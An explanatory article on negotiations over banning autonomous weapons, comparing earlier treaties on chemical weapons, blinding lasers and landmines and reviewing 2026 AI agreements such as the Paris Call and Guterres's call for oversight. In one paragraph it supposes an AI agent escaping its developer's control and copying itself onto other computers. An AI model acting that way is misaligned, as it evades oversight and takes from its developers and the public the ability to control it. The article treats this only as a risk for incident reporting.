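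Export rules, like the chip controls that slow Chinese developers, work best on things that few companies make. They might stop a manufacturer from shipping a thousand finished drones to a militia, but they would do much less to stop the militia from buying components, many of which are ordinary consumer goods.

States that used these remedies together would probably detect large-scale violations but miss small ones. An army might hide a ten-drone test indefinitely. If it used 10,000 drones, the enemy would capture some that had failed to explode, and many soldiers and engineers would know about them. This kind of verification would protect a country better against a long build-up than against a sudden attack.

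### Chemical weapons, blinding lasers and landmines

Earlier agreements on weapons have had very different results:

| | Chemical weapons | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel landmines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agreement | 1993 convention, after a 1925 ban on use | 1995 protocol | 1997 convention |
| Usefulness in battle | Limited against troops with masks and suits | Small | Considerable, and cheap |
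| How violations come to light | Inspections, and samples from soil and victims | Eye injuries, with no inspectors | Mines in the ground, and victims |
| Who stayed outside | Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan | Dozens of states, but not the United States, Russia or China | The United States, Russia, China, India and others |
| Compliance | Members destroyed all the stocks they declared, but Syria kept using the weapons | No known widespread use | Good among members for decades, then several left |

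Chemical weapons are the most encouraging case for verification. Nerve agents leave traces that a laboratory can identify weeks later, and a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspects factories. Even so, Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. OPCW investigators later identified its air force as responsible for several attacks, but inspectors had been unable to stop them. Autonomous weapons leave no comparable trace, because a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same injuries as one killed by a piloted drone.

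Governments banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them. This precedent supports acting early, but armies also gave up little, since they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers. It is probably too late to ban autonomous weapons on the same terms, because several armies are already developing them and such weapons can keep operating when jamming cuts off their human operators.

Landmines are the closest comparison to autonomous weapons, since a mine also kills without anyone choosing the victim. The 1997 convention makes much the same distinction as a ban on autonomous weapons would. It prohibits mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them, but allows similar devices if a soldier sets them off by remote control. Some devices work either way, depending on whether the soldier attaches a tripwire, so the convention's members accepted a rule that they could not fully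 verify by looking at the weapon.

Supporters negotiated the landmine convention outside the forum that requires consensus, so no military power could block it. A group of states could do the same for autonomous weapons. RBC-Ukraine reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch thinks 15 months is enough to agree a treaty. South Africa also wants a negotiated agreement, but it warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. Diplomats in News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) said that a ban would be of little use if the countries that joined it made no such weapons themselves.

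The treaty banning antipersonnel mines may have influenced some countries that never joined it. The United States stayed out but barely used the mines for about three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Russia also stayed out and has laid enormous numbers of them in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they were leaving the treaty, and Ukraine's president signed a decree to leave as well. Members gave up a useful weapon while they felt safe, but some abandoned the ban when they feared invasion. States would probably treat a ban on autonomous weapons the same way.

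Hogg's *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (2023) describes Hinton's call that year for governments not to build battlefield robots. This goes further than a ban on use, which would leave armies free to prepare. After the 1925 protocol banned the use of chemical weapons, many countries kept large stocks in case an enemy used them first. But a ban on building robot soldiers would be harder to check, because a drone in a factory might become one after a single software update, whereas investigators can at least examine a strike. Hinton's wording is also broad enough to cover machines that a person controls, which few armies would now give up.

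### Groups that sign nothing

Militias and criminal gangs don't take part in the Geneva conferences where states discuss limits. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told Alabama Public Radio that some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, are easy to buy or even make. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the conference.

The law of war still binds every party to an armed conflict, including rebels, so a militia that massacres villagers with drones commits a war crime whether or not it has signed a treaty. The December draft repeated this and said that states must act against violations by people under their jurisdiction. A treaty could go further by requiring members to criminalize building or selling these weapons, guard their own stocks, and help each other trace captured drones. Police could then arrest a supplier before an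 attack.

Some armed groups may also accept limits voluntarily because they want recognition or foreign support. Dozens have signed pledges against antipersonnel mines with Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation. Groups that want to terrorise civilians are the least likely to make such promises. A treaty could help against them mainly by making good weapons scarcer. A gang that has to build its own drones will probably have fewer and worse ones than one that can buy from an army's supplier.

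### Agreements on AI in general

Two other initiatives in November 2026 dealt with AI risks more broadly. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

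The alerts could be useful if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and copied itself onto other computers, because an early warning would help every country, including the developer's rivals. A company might hesitate to admit an embarrassing failure, but it would have a reason to want the same warning from others. But a government would not report killings by its robot soldiers as an incident if it had intended them.

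On 23 November, two days after the Geneva conference ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight would go well beyond the Paris Call, particularly if the overseers could examine AI systems without an invitation. It would also need to include the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that four days before Guterres's appeal, President Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

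Guterres had asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but the Geneva conference has made that deadline impossible to meet within the UN's consensus forum. He leaves office at the end of the year (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue both the treaty and the wider framework.
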